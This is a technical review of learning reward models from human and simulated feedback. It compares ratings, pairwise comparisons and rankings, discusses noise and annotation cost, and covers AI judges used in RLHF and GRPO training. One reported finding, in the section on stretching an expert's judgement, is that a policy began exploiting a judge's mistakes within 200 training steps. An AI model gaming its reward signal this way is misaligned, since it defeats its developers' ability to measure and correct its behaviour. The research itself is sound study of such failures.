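The ratings came from dividing the range of clip totals into ten equal-width bands. Each reward model learned from 10,000 clips or 10,000 groups of steps and then stayed fixed while a new policy trained on it.

Every kind of feedback was competitive in at least one environment. In three environments, some kinds led to policies as good as the expert. In others, such as the swimming robot and the four-legged Ant, policies did much worse than those trained on the true reward. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally did best, though demonstrations did better on the swimming robot. Ordinary comparisons had no general advantage, and Metz and colleagues conclude that their results challenge the "presumed superiority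 of comparative feedback".

Metz and colleagues then added random noise to the rewards behind the answers. A comparison flipped when the noise reversed the order of the two clips' total rewards, so most errors occurred on pairs with similar totals. As the noise grew, the reward models trained on ratings and comparisons drifted further from the true reward than those trained on descriptions. Moderate noise sometimes improved the trained policy, perhaps because it kept the reward model from relying on tiny differences between clips. They note that this way of adding noise may understate human error, since people also misclick on easy pairs.

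With only a small part of the data, results from ratings and descriptions got noticeably worse, while results from comparisons held up relatively well. Metz and colleagues caution that they computed the rating bands and the groups from the full data before discarding most of it, so someone who had collected only a few answers would get different bands and coarser groups.

### What the descriptions contained

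The success of descriptions is less surprising given what the program put into them. It sorted the steps, about 500,000 from 10,000 clips of 50 steps each, into 10,000 groups by similarity, typically with about 50 steps per group, and gave the reward model each group's average true reward. The reward model has to predict the reward of a single step, and a description very nearly provides it. A rating gives only one of ten numbers for a whole clip, so the model has to learn how to divide it among 50 steps.

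A person could hardly supply such descriptions, because they would have to look at the average joint angles, speeds and motor commands of a group of similar moments and state a precise reward for it. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult. The descriptions are also much more detailed than feature ratings such as "correct" and "concise", so their success provides little evidence about additive rewards for text.

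The comparisons of descriptions also did well, even though each one shows only which of two groups is better. This suggests that much of the advantage came from judging small, evenly spread pieces of behaviour, and less from having numerical scores. That seems to conflict with Christiano and colleagues' finding that single frames worked much worse than clips. However, they had only 700 comparisons, and their frames came from wherever the policy happened to be, whereas the 10,000 groups here were spread over everything the policies did.

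Metz and colleagues also left out pairs of clips whose totals differed by less than a tenth of the standard deviation. This favours ordinary comparisons, because people make most of their errors on near-ties, and the results with the four-legged robot in *B-Pref* suggest that forcing a choice on them can do harm. The effect is probably small, since the filter would remove only about 6 percent of random pairs if the totals followed a normal distribution.

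The noise levels are also hard to compare. Metz and colleagues scaled the noise for each kind of feedback to the range of its values, but nobody knows whether a person who is off by one point on a ten-point scale would be off by a tenth of the range when describing a robot's posture. They recommend measuring this with people.

### A reward can look wrong and still work

In the same experiments, a reward model that closely matched the true reward did not reliably produce a good policy. On the Ant robot, the learned rewards correlated strongly with the true reward, but the policies were mediocre. On a simulated humanoid, the correlation was lower, especially for demonstrations, but the policies came close to expert level.

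Part of the explanation is that different rewards can favour the same behaviour. In the earlier maze example, the original and shaped rewards lead to the same best route, yet their correlation over the three steps is −0.56. A reward model can also match the known reward closely and still produce poor behaviour, because researchers measure the match on clips they already have. A policy in training can move into situations that those clips don't cover, where the reward model may be badly wrong. Metz and colleagues never updated their reward models while the policy trained, so any such errors went uncorrected.

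A test that stops after fitting the reward model can therefore make the model look better or worse than it is. But training a policy in a large environment takes a lot of compute, and some researchers skip this step.

### Comparing imagined outcomes

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, 2026) studies tasks where producing real clips would be slow or dangerous: setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a diabetes patient and controlling self-driving cars on a highway. A language model proposes a small set of features, such as the share of people who are critically ill and the strictness of the lockdown. A program then creates hypothetical outcomes by drawing a random value for each feature, and the overseer compares these outcomes in pairs. The learned reward is a weighted sum of the features.

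The two outcomes in a pair differ in at most two features, so each question is about one trade-off. In one of the true rewards for the pandemic task, having 1 percent of the population critically ill is as bad as the strictest lockdown. An overseer with this reward would prefer the lockdown to an outcome with 2 percent critically ill and no restrictions, but would prefer no restrictions if only half a percent were critically ill. Enough such answers determine the relative weights of the two features.

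Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ranked 500 real trajectories under the learned and the true rewards, then scored how well the two rankings agreed, from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). With 2,000 noisy comparisons from a simulated overseer, the method scored between 0.71 and 0.94 on the pandemic and insulin tasks. Asking a language model to write the reward function directly was much less reliable, even when the model was given a detailed description of the true reward, although it did slightly better where every method did well.

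These scores probably overstate the method's performance. The true reward applies to real events, not to imagined feature values, so the researchers approximated it with a second reward, which they fitted to the true ranking of 500 trajectories. They later used the same 500 trajectories for the evaluation, so the simulated overseer's answers contained information about the test.

A second experiment avoids the problem. A language model compared the imagined outcomes after reading a description like one a careful person might write. For one of the insulin rewards, the learned reward scored 0.85, while a reward function that the language model wrote from the same description scored 0.27. For one of the traffic rewards, the learned reward did worse than the written one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained no policies on any of these rewards, so the experiment shows agreement about rankings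 but not whether a policy would behave well. The results also don't show whether people can judge imagined outcomes that may be physically impossible.

### From simulated overseers to people

Christiano and colleagues also tested the same tasks with people, which gives some idea of how well a simulated overseer can replace human ones. On the robot tasks, human comparisons were usually 50 to 100 percent as useful as simulated ones. On most of the Atari games, 5,500 human comparisons worked about as well as the same number of simulated ones or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40 percent fewer simulated ones. They attributed the shortfall to labelling errors, differences between contractors and the uneven pace at which the contractors worked. Each result with human feedback comes from a single run, so these ratios are rough.

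On two tasks, people's answers worked better than those of the program, which always followed the true reward. People judging the Ant robot were told to prefer clips where it was standing upright, and it learned to walk faster from their answers than from the simulated ones. In the racing game Enduro, a policy rarely overtakes another car by chance, so it learns little from the true reward. People tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the resulting policy beat the one trained on the true reward with a comparable algorithm. In both cases, people helped because their answers departed from the true reward.

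Muslimani and Taylor argue that tests with real people are essential, citing 2024 work by Metcalf and colleagues that found preference learning gives different results with simulated feedback than with human feedback. Muslimani and Taylor used simulated overseers for their main experiments, with both ratings and comparisons, and then ran a study with 16 people.

A simulated overseer also has a complete and consistent reward, while a person's preferences may have gaps. Suppose a robot sorts blocks from a conveyor belt with four squares. Its overseer thinks a block's position gets worse by 1 with each square it moves towards the exit, but has no view on whether a block is better off on the belt or on the floor. To build a single reward from these preferences, a program has to choose how the values of the belt squares compare with the value of the floor. If it gives both places an average value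 of zero, the four squares are worth 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, and the robot gets a reward of 1.5 for picking a block up off the floor and putting it back at the start of the belt. The overseer would find this absurd, even though it is consistent with all the preferences they stated.

One more answer would fix the problem. If the overseer decides that the first square is as good as the floor, the values become 0, −1, −2 and −3. Other cases are harder, such as when the overseer gives stronger or weaker answers depending on how a question is phrased, or cares more about red blocks than blue ones while believing that colour shouldn't matter. Until someone decides which of these views takes priority, there is no true reward for a reward model to recover. Tests with a hidden reward can't reveal this problem because the researchers chose the reward in advance.

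The failures that happened despite perfect answers are the results that apply best to human overseers. The endless rallies in Pong came from judging only the agent's early behaviour, and more careful overseers would not have prevented them. Comparing clips of equal length hides the value of continuing an episode, whoever makes the comparison. The failure to discover good behaviour applies less fully, because people can reward partial progress, as they did in Enduro.

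The rankings of different kinds of feedback in these tests don't transfer well to human ratings of text. Descriptions did well, but in a form that people can't provide. Exact totals did badly on the robots because they varied so much in size, which ratings on a five-point scale can't do. Their limited range makes human ratings more like the clipped Atari rewards, where neither scores nor comparisons were consistently better, but human ratings are also inconsistent in a way that the simulated scores were not.

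The number of comparisons needed in these tests doesn't tell us how many are needed for language either. The reward models for robots and games started with no knowledge of their tasks, while a reward model for text usually starts from a trained language model. On the other hand, what makes a good answer to an arbitrary question is far more complicated than a robot's true reward in these tests, which is a short formula over positions and speeds.

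## Noise and cost of human feedback

Unlike simulated overseers, people are slow and inconsistent, so a developer also has to consider how much an hour of human feedback reveals about the true reward.

One argument for comparisons is that noise in separate scores can hide a small difference. Suppose an overseer scores two business plans by the profit each would bring over ten years. The plans differ in a single paragraph, their true values are 500 and 505, and each estimate has a typical error of 100. The difference between the two estimates then has a typical error of 141, so the better plan gets the higher score only 51 percent of the time. An overseer who reads the plans side by side can judge only the paragraph that differs. If that judgement has a typical error of 5, the overseer picks the better plan 84 percent of the time. Averaging separate scores would take about 800 scores per plan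 to reach the same precision.

This argument works if most of the error concerns something the two outputs share, such as the future of the shop's neighbourhood, and the overseer estimates it afresh for each score. If the overseer made the same mistake in both scores, subtracting them would remove it without a comparison. If the overseer misreads each plan in a different way, a comparison also contains both errors.

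### Seven tasks with crowd workers

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested both formats on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 people and randomly assigned each person to score or compare items. Scorers gave a number for every item, such as the age of a person in a photograph. Comparers saw the items in pairs and picked the one they thought had the larger number, such as the older person.

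To put the errors on the same footing, the researchers turned each scorer's numbers into comparisons by checking which of two consecutive items had the higher score. A tie counted as half an error. Taglines and search results have no correct scores, so for those two tasks the error is how often people disagreed with one another. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, later revised several of the figures, and these are the revised ones:

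| Task | Error when comparing | Error after sorting scores | Median time comparing | Median time scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 17% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
| Distances between cities | 17% | 20% | 84 s | 144 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 29% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% | 316 s | 525 s |
| Relevance of search results | 31% | 35% | 105 s | 185 s |
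| Quality of taglines | 44% | 42% | 251 s | 342 s |

Comparing directly gave fewer errors in six of the seven tasks, and the advantage was large for circles and piano notes. The other differences were 2 to 4 points, which could be chance with about 50 people doing each version. The biggest revision was for distances, where the 2014 figure for sorted scores was 46 percent.

Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two items by scoring each one and subtracting. If they did, sorting their scores would never do worse than asking them to compare directly. Differences in how generous or strict raters are can't explain the extra errors in the sorted scores, because the researchers sorted each person's scores separately. The pattern across tasks fits the argument about shared errors. People who see two circles together can tell which is larger without estimating either area. To judge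 which of two paragraphs has more spelling mistakes, they have to search both, and comparing hardly helped on that task.

The times are harder to interpret because they are for whole tasks. The comparison version took 27 to 56 percent less time, but Shah and colleagues don't state how many pairs it contained. If each item appeared in only one pair, people gave half as many answers, and a comparison took between 0.9 and 1.5 times as long as a score, with a median of 1.1. Two details suggest that each item did appear only once. The pairs in the age task didn't link all ten photographs together, which fits that design. And if the spelling task had as many pairs as paragraphs, people checked two paragraphs in 60 percent of the time that scorers needed for one, which seems unlikely. So comparisons probably saved time per item, but not per answer.

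### The same rate, with loose constants

A score can take many values and a comparison only two, so lower error per answer doesn't settle which format gives better estimates overall. Shah and colleagues study this for d items whose true qualities lie between −B and B. People make n judgements, which the researchers spread evenly over the items or over the pairs. Scores have normal errors with standard deviation σ_c, and comparisons follow Thurstone's model with noise σ_o. For large n, the lowest average squared error per item that any method can guarantee is:

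scores: σ_c² · d/n

comparisons: between 0.0008κ · σ_o² · d/n and (5/κ²) · σ_o² · d/n

Here κ = Φ(2B/σ_o) · [1 − Φ(2B/σ_o)], and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In both formats, doubling the number of judgements halves the error, and doubling the number of items doubles the error. So if the noise is the same, the format that is better for a small project is also better for a large one.

Developers can seldom use the theorem to tell which format that is. If B equals σ_o, κ is 0.022, and the constant for comparisons lies between 0.00002 and 10,000. Comparisons are then certain to be better only if scores are over 100 times as noisy, and scores are certain to be better only if comparisons are more than about 240 times as noisy. Shah and colleagues advise developers to collect a few judgements of each kind on items with known answers and measure the noise.

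They also combined the answers of five randomly chosen people from each version and repeated this 100 times. After the estimates and true values were rescaled to run from −1 to 1, comparisons had a lower average squared error for distances (0.168 against 0.330) and piano notes (0.444 against 0.508), while scores did slightly better for spelling mistakes (0.350 against 0.358). The distance result is doubtful. The order of the combined scores had a Kendall's tau of only 0.085 (1 is a perfect order and 0 a random one). A tau that low fits people who get 46 percent of pairs wrong, as in the 2014 table, but not people who get 20 percent wrong. The 2015 version repeats the same tau.

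### What one comparison is worth

Assuming a Bradley–Terry overseer gives a more exact exchange rate. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, use the Fisher information, a standard measure of how precisely data determine a quantity. One comparison contributes p(1 − p) to the information about the gap in reward between two outputs, where p is the chance that the overseer picks the better one. After N comparisons, the variance of the estimated gap is therefore about:

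1 / [N · p(1 − p)]

When two outputs are equally good, a rater prefers each with probability 0.5, and one comparison is as informative as a direct measurement of their reward gap with a variance of 4. When the gap is 3, the rater prefers the better output with probability 0.95, and the equivalent variance rises to about 22.

If each score has an error with standard deviation s, in the same units as the gap, the difference between two scores has variance 2s², regardless of the gap. Near a tie, one comparison is as informative as two scores when 2s² = 4, so s is about 1.4. At a gap of 3, the same is true when s is about 3.3.

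If people compared two outputs by scoring each and subtracting, the Bradley–Terry model would imply that each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.28. The difference between two such scores has a variance of 3.3. A comparison is at best as informative as a measurement of the gap with a variance of 4, so scores would be more informative at every gap. For comparisons to be more informative, the two outputs must share some errors that cancel when people compare them. Near a tie, a little cancellation is enough, because recording only the winner loses 18 percent of the information in the score difference. At a gap of 3, it loses 85 percent.

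To include cost, multiply each variance by the time the judgements take. If a comparison takes time t_c and a score takes t_s, comparisons give more precision per hour when:

t_c / [p(1 − p)] < 2s² · 2t_s

Near a tie, this simplifies to s² > t_c/t_s. When texts are long, annotators spend most of their time reading, and a comparison requires reading two outputs, so t_c is close to 2t_s. The crowd workers judged short items, so t_c may have been close to t_s.

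| Gap in reward | Variance per comparison | Comparisons win if s is above (t_c = 2t_s) | Comparisons win if s is above (t_c = t_s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 5.1 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 9.5 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 22.1 | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 56.6 | 5.3 | 3.8 |

Comparisons are therefore best for outputs of similar quality, and scores are best for telling good outputs from terrible ones. The table slightly overestimates the value of comparisons when there are more than two outputs, because each score helps measure the gap to every other output. With four outputs of nearly equal quality and t_c = 2t_s, comparisons are better only if s is above 1.7, and with very many outputs this threshold rises to 2.

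The rule treats all errors as independent, so it leaves out differences between raters, which affect scores more than comparisons. It also treats the two formats as alternatives, although someone who has read both outputs can score and compare them with little extra reading. They can also state how much better one output is, as in the payment questions, which took only slightly longer than plain comparisons. Unlike a plain choice, a stated difference doesn't lose precision when one output is much better, unless people judge large differences less accurately.

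### Rankings and links between outputs

If annotators spend most of their time reading, ranking several outputs at once yields more information per output read. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to larger sets. The probability of picking an output as the best is the exponential of its reward divided by the sum of the exponentials of all the rewards in the set. A ranking then amounts to picking the best output, then the best of the rest, and so on.

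Under the model, if four outputs are nearly equal in quality, an overseer who compares them as two separate pairs provides two independent comparisons. Picking only the best of the four provides as much information as 1.5 independent comparisons, and ranking all four provides as much as 3.8. The ranking contains six pairs, but they provide less information than six independent comparisons because some of their information overlaps. Under the same assumptions, a ranking of nine outputs, the largest number that the InstructGPT contractors ranked, contains 36 pairs and provides as much information as about 12 independent comparisons.

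These figures are based on the assumption that people judge as carefully in a large set as in a pair. Shah and colleagues expect noise to grow with the number of options, and cite advice from psychology to show people no more than seven at a time. They prove that when people pick the best of a small set, the error scales with the number of items and samples as it does for pairs, up to a constant factor.

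A developer can get more accurate estimates from the same number of comparisons by choosing which outputs to pair. Suppose there are ten similar outputs and 90 comparisons. If people compare each output only with the next one in a chain, each link gets ten comparisons. Errors add up along the chain, so the estimated gap between the two ends has a variance of 3.6. If people instead compare every output with one reference output, the estimated gap between any two of the others has a variance of 0.8. Spreading the comparisons evenly over all 45 pairs lowers it to 0.4. Shah and colleagues tested five such patterns on the circle, age and distance tasks, with 140 people per task. Comparing all pairs generally worked best and the chain worst, as their theory predicts.

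### Choosing which questions to ask

The variance rule favours close pairs if the goal is to measure one particular gap. A reward model based on features has to learn weights, and pairs that are further apart are better for that. Shen and colleagues show that a comparison's information about a weight is p(1 − p) times the squared difference in the feature. Suppose there is one feature, with a weight of 1, and a developer can choose outputs that differ in it by any amount. A pair with equal rewards gives no information about the weight, because both outputs have the same amount of the feature. The most informative pair has a reward gap of 2.4, where people choose the better output 92 percent of the time. A much wider gap gives little information because the result is almost certain, as in Shen and colleagues' example of a chess match between a world champion and a beginner. They compared eight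 ways of choosing pairs, using three language models and two datasets, and found that two classical methods based on this information gave the best and most stable results.

A comparison can also be informative about the reward without helping to improve the policy. If a policy already avoids answers C and D to the Mars question, measuring the gap between them precisely won't improve it. In *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Li and Yan (2025) therefore choose comparisons to reduce uncertainty about the reward gaps that matter most for improving the policy. They prove that, in a simplified setting, the total reward lost during learning grows more slowly than the number of comparisons.

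The largest reported savings come from Google DeepMind. In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) had a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model write sixteen answers to each prompt. A hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predicted which answer the overseer would prefer in every pair, and the program asked the overseer about the pair on which their predictions varied most. This differs from choosing the pair with the most even predicted split. For example, if a prompt asks whether a text expresses a positive or a negative sentiment, people may well split evenly between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", but their choice reveals little. The program selected "positive" and "Neutral." instead.

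With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, this method matched standard training with 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's answers. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, but only by extending fitted curves. Part of the tenfold reduction comes from updating both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons, which helped even when the program chose pairs at random. A larger reward model judged the pairs, and its choices followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the reduction might be smaller with real people.

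A test with a much smaller model showed smaller gains. Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025), in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, trained a reward model with 70 million parameters on 1,400 comparisons from another simulated annotator. Choosing the pairs instead of drawing them at random raised the model's accuracy from 56.1 to 59.7 percent at the best of five settings. With 3,500 comparisons, accuracy rose from 54.9 to 63.5 percent, but that was a single run, and the model trained on random pairs did worse than it had with 1,400. All these accuracies are close to the 50 percent expected from guessing.

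Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), however, found almost no benefit from selecting comparisons. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, they trained four models of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, using comparisons of each model's latest answers. Their program selected the prompts with the most uncertain answers, then the pairs with the widest predicted gaps. The resulting policies beat the starting models about as often as policies trained on random pairs did, and each round of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Selection did help in one case, a harmlessness task on which some runs of a 2-billion-parameter model collapsed when trained on random pairs. The model's average accuracy on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with random pairs but stayed level with selected ones.

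These results don't contradict those of Asghari and colleagues, because Oh and colleagues tested only one selection method and used fresh answers in both conditions. Fresh answers explain part of DeepMind's savings, and the random pairs already had that advantage. Asghari and colleagues also found that methods without a separate reward model, such as DPO, could not compete with theirs.

Pairs with a large predicted difference in quality worked better in *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), which drew answers from 30 models and had an AI judge label the chosen pairs. With as little as a sixth of the labelled data, models trained on these pairs matched or beat models trained on conventionally chosen pairs. The judge also assessed only two answers per prompt, while the original UltraFeedback procedure requires four and all 30 would be needed to find the true best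 and worst.

A policy can learn from the excellent answer in a lopsided pair, even though the comparison itself provides little information. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reports that the quality of the preferred answer matters most, and that widening the gap helps mainly because it brings in better preferred answers. This doesn't explain why the selected pairs also produced good reward models. The wide range of models may have helped there, since pairs with larger differences in features can reveal more about the weights.

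### Stretching an expert's judgement

For some tasks, so few experts can judge the outputs well that even the best choice of questions yields too few answers. A developer can then train an AI judge to imitate the experts. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) tested this with a strong AI model as the expert. The policies were an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, which wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which planned experiments in AI alignment. The expert scored each output and wrote a detailed critique of it.

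The judge started as a copy of the policy model, so it was much weaker than the expert. As in the usual training loop, the researchers kept updating the judge with the expert's assessments of the policy's new outputs. They measured how much of the improvement from training directly on the expert's scores each method recovered:

| Method | Stories: improvement recovered | Stories: saving in expert judgements | Plans: improvement recovered | Plans: saving in expert judgements |
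|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with no expert guidance | 8% | – | 39% | – |
| Judge with a rubric based on critiques | up to 35% | 50 times fewer | about 35% | 30 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on critiques | about 80% | up to 20 times fewer | 100% | 10 times fewer |
| Judge fine-tuned on more critiques | 100% | 3 times fewer | 100% | less than 10 times fewer |

For the experiment plans, the rubric did not improve the judge. Fine-tuning worked on both tasks but depended on the critiques. When Ye and Benton trained the story judge on the same number of scores without critiques, the policy began to exploit the judge's mistakes within 200 training steps of each update. A judge trained on critiques without scores did as well as one trained on both. Choosing outputs on which the judge was uncertain, or disagreed with the expert, produced no better rubrics than choosing at random.

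The reduction is measured in judgements, not hours, and a critique takes a person much longer to write than a score. If it takes ten times as long, needing a tenth as many judgements saves no time. The total is also large for human experts. Of the fine-tuned judges for experiment plans, even the one that needed less feedback used 3,000 critiques before training began and 1,500 more at each update. At ten minutes per critique, the first batch alone would take 500 hours. Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. A human expert may also be less consistent than the AI model used in their place.

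## Scores against comparisons in training language models

Researchers need both scores and comparisons of the same texts to find out which train better language models, but most public datasets contain only one kind. Kreutzer and colleagues (2018) and Wang and colleagues (2024) collected both from people. Most later tests use AI judges, which can score or compare any texts.

### Translations in 2018

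Kreutzer and colleagues had 16 students score 800 translations and 14 other students compare the same translations in 400 pairs. Each pair contained two translations of one German sentence, one from a general system and one from a system adapted to TED talks. The students comparing them could pick either translation or state no preference.

The two formats were about equally reliable. Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.24 for comparisons, 0.23 for raw scores and 0.28 for standardised scores. The gap between comparisons and standardised scores was not statistically significant. The students judged a quarter of the material twice. They agreed with their earlier answers more when comparing (0.51) than when scoring (0.40), but with so few raters this difference could be chance. They found comparing slightly easier than scoring.

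Raters giving scores disagreed because they struggled to weigh different kinds of errors against each other, while raters making comparisons disagreed because they struggled when both translations were similar or equally bad. Keeping only the most self-consistent raters raised agreement to 0.51 for scores and 0.39 for comparisons. Removing the most disputed items instead made agreement slightly higher for comparisons (0.35) than for scores (0.32).

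Scores nevertheless trained better models. Kreutzer and colleagues tested each reward model by how well its rewards tracked the quality of new translations, which they measured by the number of edits needed to match a reference. They then trained the translation system on each reward model. They also repeated the experiment with a program that supplied the judgements from each translation's overlap with a reference:

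| Source of judgements | Correlation with quality, scores | Correlation with quality, comparisons | BLEU, scores | BLEU, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 0.22 | 0.13 | 28.1 | 27.8 |
| Program | 0.26 | 0.13 | 28.2 | 27.8 |

The untrained system's BLEU was 27.0, so both scores and comparisons helped. Kreutzer and colleagues conclude that reliable feedback leads to better reward models. But scores had at least as large an advantage over comparisons when a program supplied the judgements, so human error can't be the main reason for that advantage.

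The test may be part of the reason, because it ranked translations of different sentences against one another, while the students compared only translations of the same sentence. Adding a constant to the rewards for all translations of one sentence doesn't change how they compare, so a reward model could rank every such pair correctly and still do badly on this test. Different constants for different sentences could also have added noise to the training of the translation system, which subtracted a running average of rewards across sentences. GRPO subtracts the average reward for the same prompt, which cancels the constants.

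The reward models were also small networks without the general knowledge of language that today's reward models start with. Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that these networks overfitted the few judgements available, especially the comparisons. Repeating the experiment today might therefore show a smaller advantage for scores, or none.

### Chatbot answers in 2024

Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with chatbot answers and a much larger model, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. Their dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, adds pairwise comparisons to an existing set of scores. Three to five annotators usually judged each pair. They scored both answers on helpfulness and four other attributes, then said which answer was better and by how much.

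The researchers dropped pairs on which the annotators disagreed widely and pairs whose average preference was close to a tie. This left 7,118 of about 10,000 pairs and raised agreement between annotators, measured by a weighted kappa that is 1 for perfect agreement, from 0.49 to 0.88. The helpfulness scores had a kappa of 0.79, but the comparisons reached 0.88 partly because the researchers had removed the hard cases.

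They tested the reward models on RewardBench:

| Training data for the reward model | RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores | 93.0 |
| Scores on all five attributes | 92.4 |
| Comparisons without preference strength | 91.5 |
| Comparisons with strength as a margin | 91.5 |
| Comparisons weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Helpfulness scores, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |
| Weighted comparisons, then helpfulness scores | 92.2 |
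| Helpfulness scores, then pairs derived from scores | 92.9 |

Scores beat plain comparisons by 1.5 points, but weighting the comparisons by preference strength reduced the gap to 0.3 points, which is too small to show that either format is better. With about 3,000 test pairs, each result has a sampling error of roughly half a point, although some of this error cancels when two models are tested on the same pairs. Wang and colleagues also tried three learning rates per method and reported the checkpoint with the best RewardBench result, which makes small differences even less reliable.

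Training on scores first and comparisons second gave the best result in the table. When the researchers replaced the annotators' comparisons with pairs derived from the scores, the improvement disappeared. This suggests the comparisons contained information that the scores lacked, which fits the earlier finding that annotators often preferred one of two equally scored answers. The reverse order worked less well. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because a reward model trained on comparisons can give rewards anywhere from about −35 to 5, so it starts with huge errors when predicting scores from 0 to 4.

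An important confound in the experiment is that the annotators saw both answers while scoring, so they could adjust one score in light of the other answer. The difference between the two scores correlated at 0.90 with the later preference. Scores from people who see only one answer at a time might be less consistent, which would make the result favour comparisons more.

The results also depended on how carefully the researchers cleaned the comparisons. When they kept the pairs with wide disagreement, the best model's result fell from 93.7 to 92.7. Using every annotation instead of the three most similar ones lowered it further, to 92.3. These losses are larger than the gap between scores and weighted comparisons.

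The study provides less evidence about trained policies. Wang and colleagues used DPO to train one policy on the annotators' comparisons and another on pairs derived from scores. On the chatbot benchmark Arena-Hard, the policy trained on comparisons scored 52.8 and the other scored 47.7, both below the starting model's 55.7. On AlpacaEval, another chatbot benchmark, they scored 40.4 and 32.6, and the starting model scored 38.1. Collecting comparisons directly worked better than deriving them from scores on both benchmarks, but the experiment did not include a policy trained on the scores themselves.

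The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm made a much bigger difference. With the same reward model, a policy trained with PPO, a widely used algorithm, scored 58.6 on Arena-Hard, while one trained with REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm, scored 85.0.

Some developers now routinely collect both scores and comparisons. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Every two weeks, annotators rated the model's new answers from 1 to 5 on nine attributes and compared them with reference answers. The ratings showed why preferences changed. Covering the whole request mattered most when the model was weak, and staying focused mattered more as it improved, so a reward with fixed weights on the attributes would have become outdated.

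### How AI judges supply rewards

A scoring judge reads a prompt and one answer and returns a number, while a comparing judge reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one. Comparing judges sometimes also give a grade or declare a tie. Many judges are generative reward models, which write an assessment before giving their verdict.

A reward model's training data and its output can take different forms. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) points out that the distinction between models that score and models that compare concerns how people use them as well as how they train them. For example, an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model learns from comparisons but scores one answer at a time.

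GRPO needs a number for every answer in a group. It turns each reward rᵢ into an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers that answer's probability:

advantage = (rᵢ − group average) / group standard deviation

Scores can go straight into this formula. A comparing judge's verdicts must first become numbers, for example by taking each answer's share of wins against the rest of the group. If the policy samples all four Mars answers, error-free judges give these results:

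| Answer | Score | Advantage from scores | Wins | Advantage from win rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short, right) | 5 | 1.26 | 3 of 3 | 1.34 |
| B (long, right) | 4 | 0.63 | 2 of 3 | 0.45 |
| C (short, wrong) | 2 | −0.63 | 1 of 3 | −0.45 |
| D (long, wrong) | 1 | −1.26 | 0 of 3 | −1.34 |

The scores put B and C twice as far apart as A and B, while the win rates space all four answers evenly.

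Now suppose that all four answers are short and right, and differ only slightly in wording. A scoring judge may give each of them a 5, and GRPO then learns nothing from them. A comparing judge can still rank them. But if it must always pick a winner, its win rates will be the same as in the table, and a trivial difference in wording will affect the policy as much as the difference between a right and a wrong answer.

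*Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026) uses comparisons to train AI agents to use tools safely. A scoring judge in this project would label each run only as appropriate or inappropriate, so two acceptable runs would get the same reward even if only one based its answer on what the tools returned. The comparing judge can rank one above the other or declare a tie, which counts as half a win.

GRPO loses differences in preference strength between prompts, whether the reward is learned from scores or comparisons. Because it divides by the standard deviation, scores of 5.0, 4.9, 4.8 and 4.7 produce the same advantages as scores of 4, 3, 2 and 1. It would also lose this information if raters stated how much they would pay for a better answer.

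### The number of calls

Comparing every pair becomes expensive as the group grows:

| Method | Calls for k answers | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score each answer | k | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Compare each answer with one reference | k | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| Run one knockout tournament | k − 1 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Compare every pair | k(k − 1)/2 | 6 | 28 | 120 |

Judging every pair in both orders doubles the number of calls in the last row. A scoring judge can also need more calls if it checks each criterion in a rubric separately.

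The number of calls is only a rough guide to running time. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to write research reports, with eight reports per prompt. Training took 11 hours on average with scores and 89 hours with comparisons of every pair. With one knockout tournament per prompt it took 60 hours, even though a tournament needs one call fewer than scoring. Much of the difference may be because a comparing judge reads two long reports per call and each tournament round has to wait for the winners of the previous one.

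### Biases of AI judges

A judge that compares two answers may favour one because of the order in which it reads them. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* notes that this position bias is especially harmful when the answers are close in quality, as they often are when one policy wrote both. A scoring judge reads only one answer, so it can't have this bias. People may also have position bias. Annotators in Wang and colleagues' study preferred the second answer in 41.6 percent of pairs and the first in 36.5 percent, although stronger models may have written more of the second answers.

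Judging each pair twice, with the order reversed, exposes position bias but doubles the number of judgments. Reflection AI found a way to avoid the second judgment. Its judge compares every answer in a group with the same reference answer, always in the same order. If being read first adds 0.1 to an answer's reward, it adds 0.1 to every reward in the group, so subtracting the group average removes the bias. This stops working when an answer's reward is already at the top or bottom of the scale.

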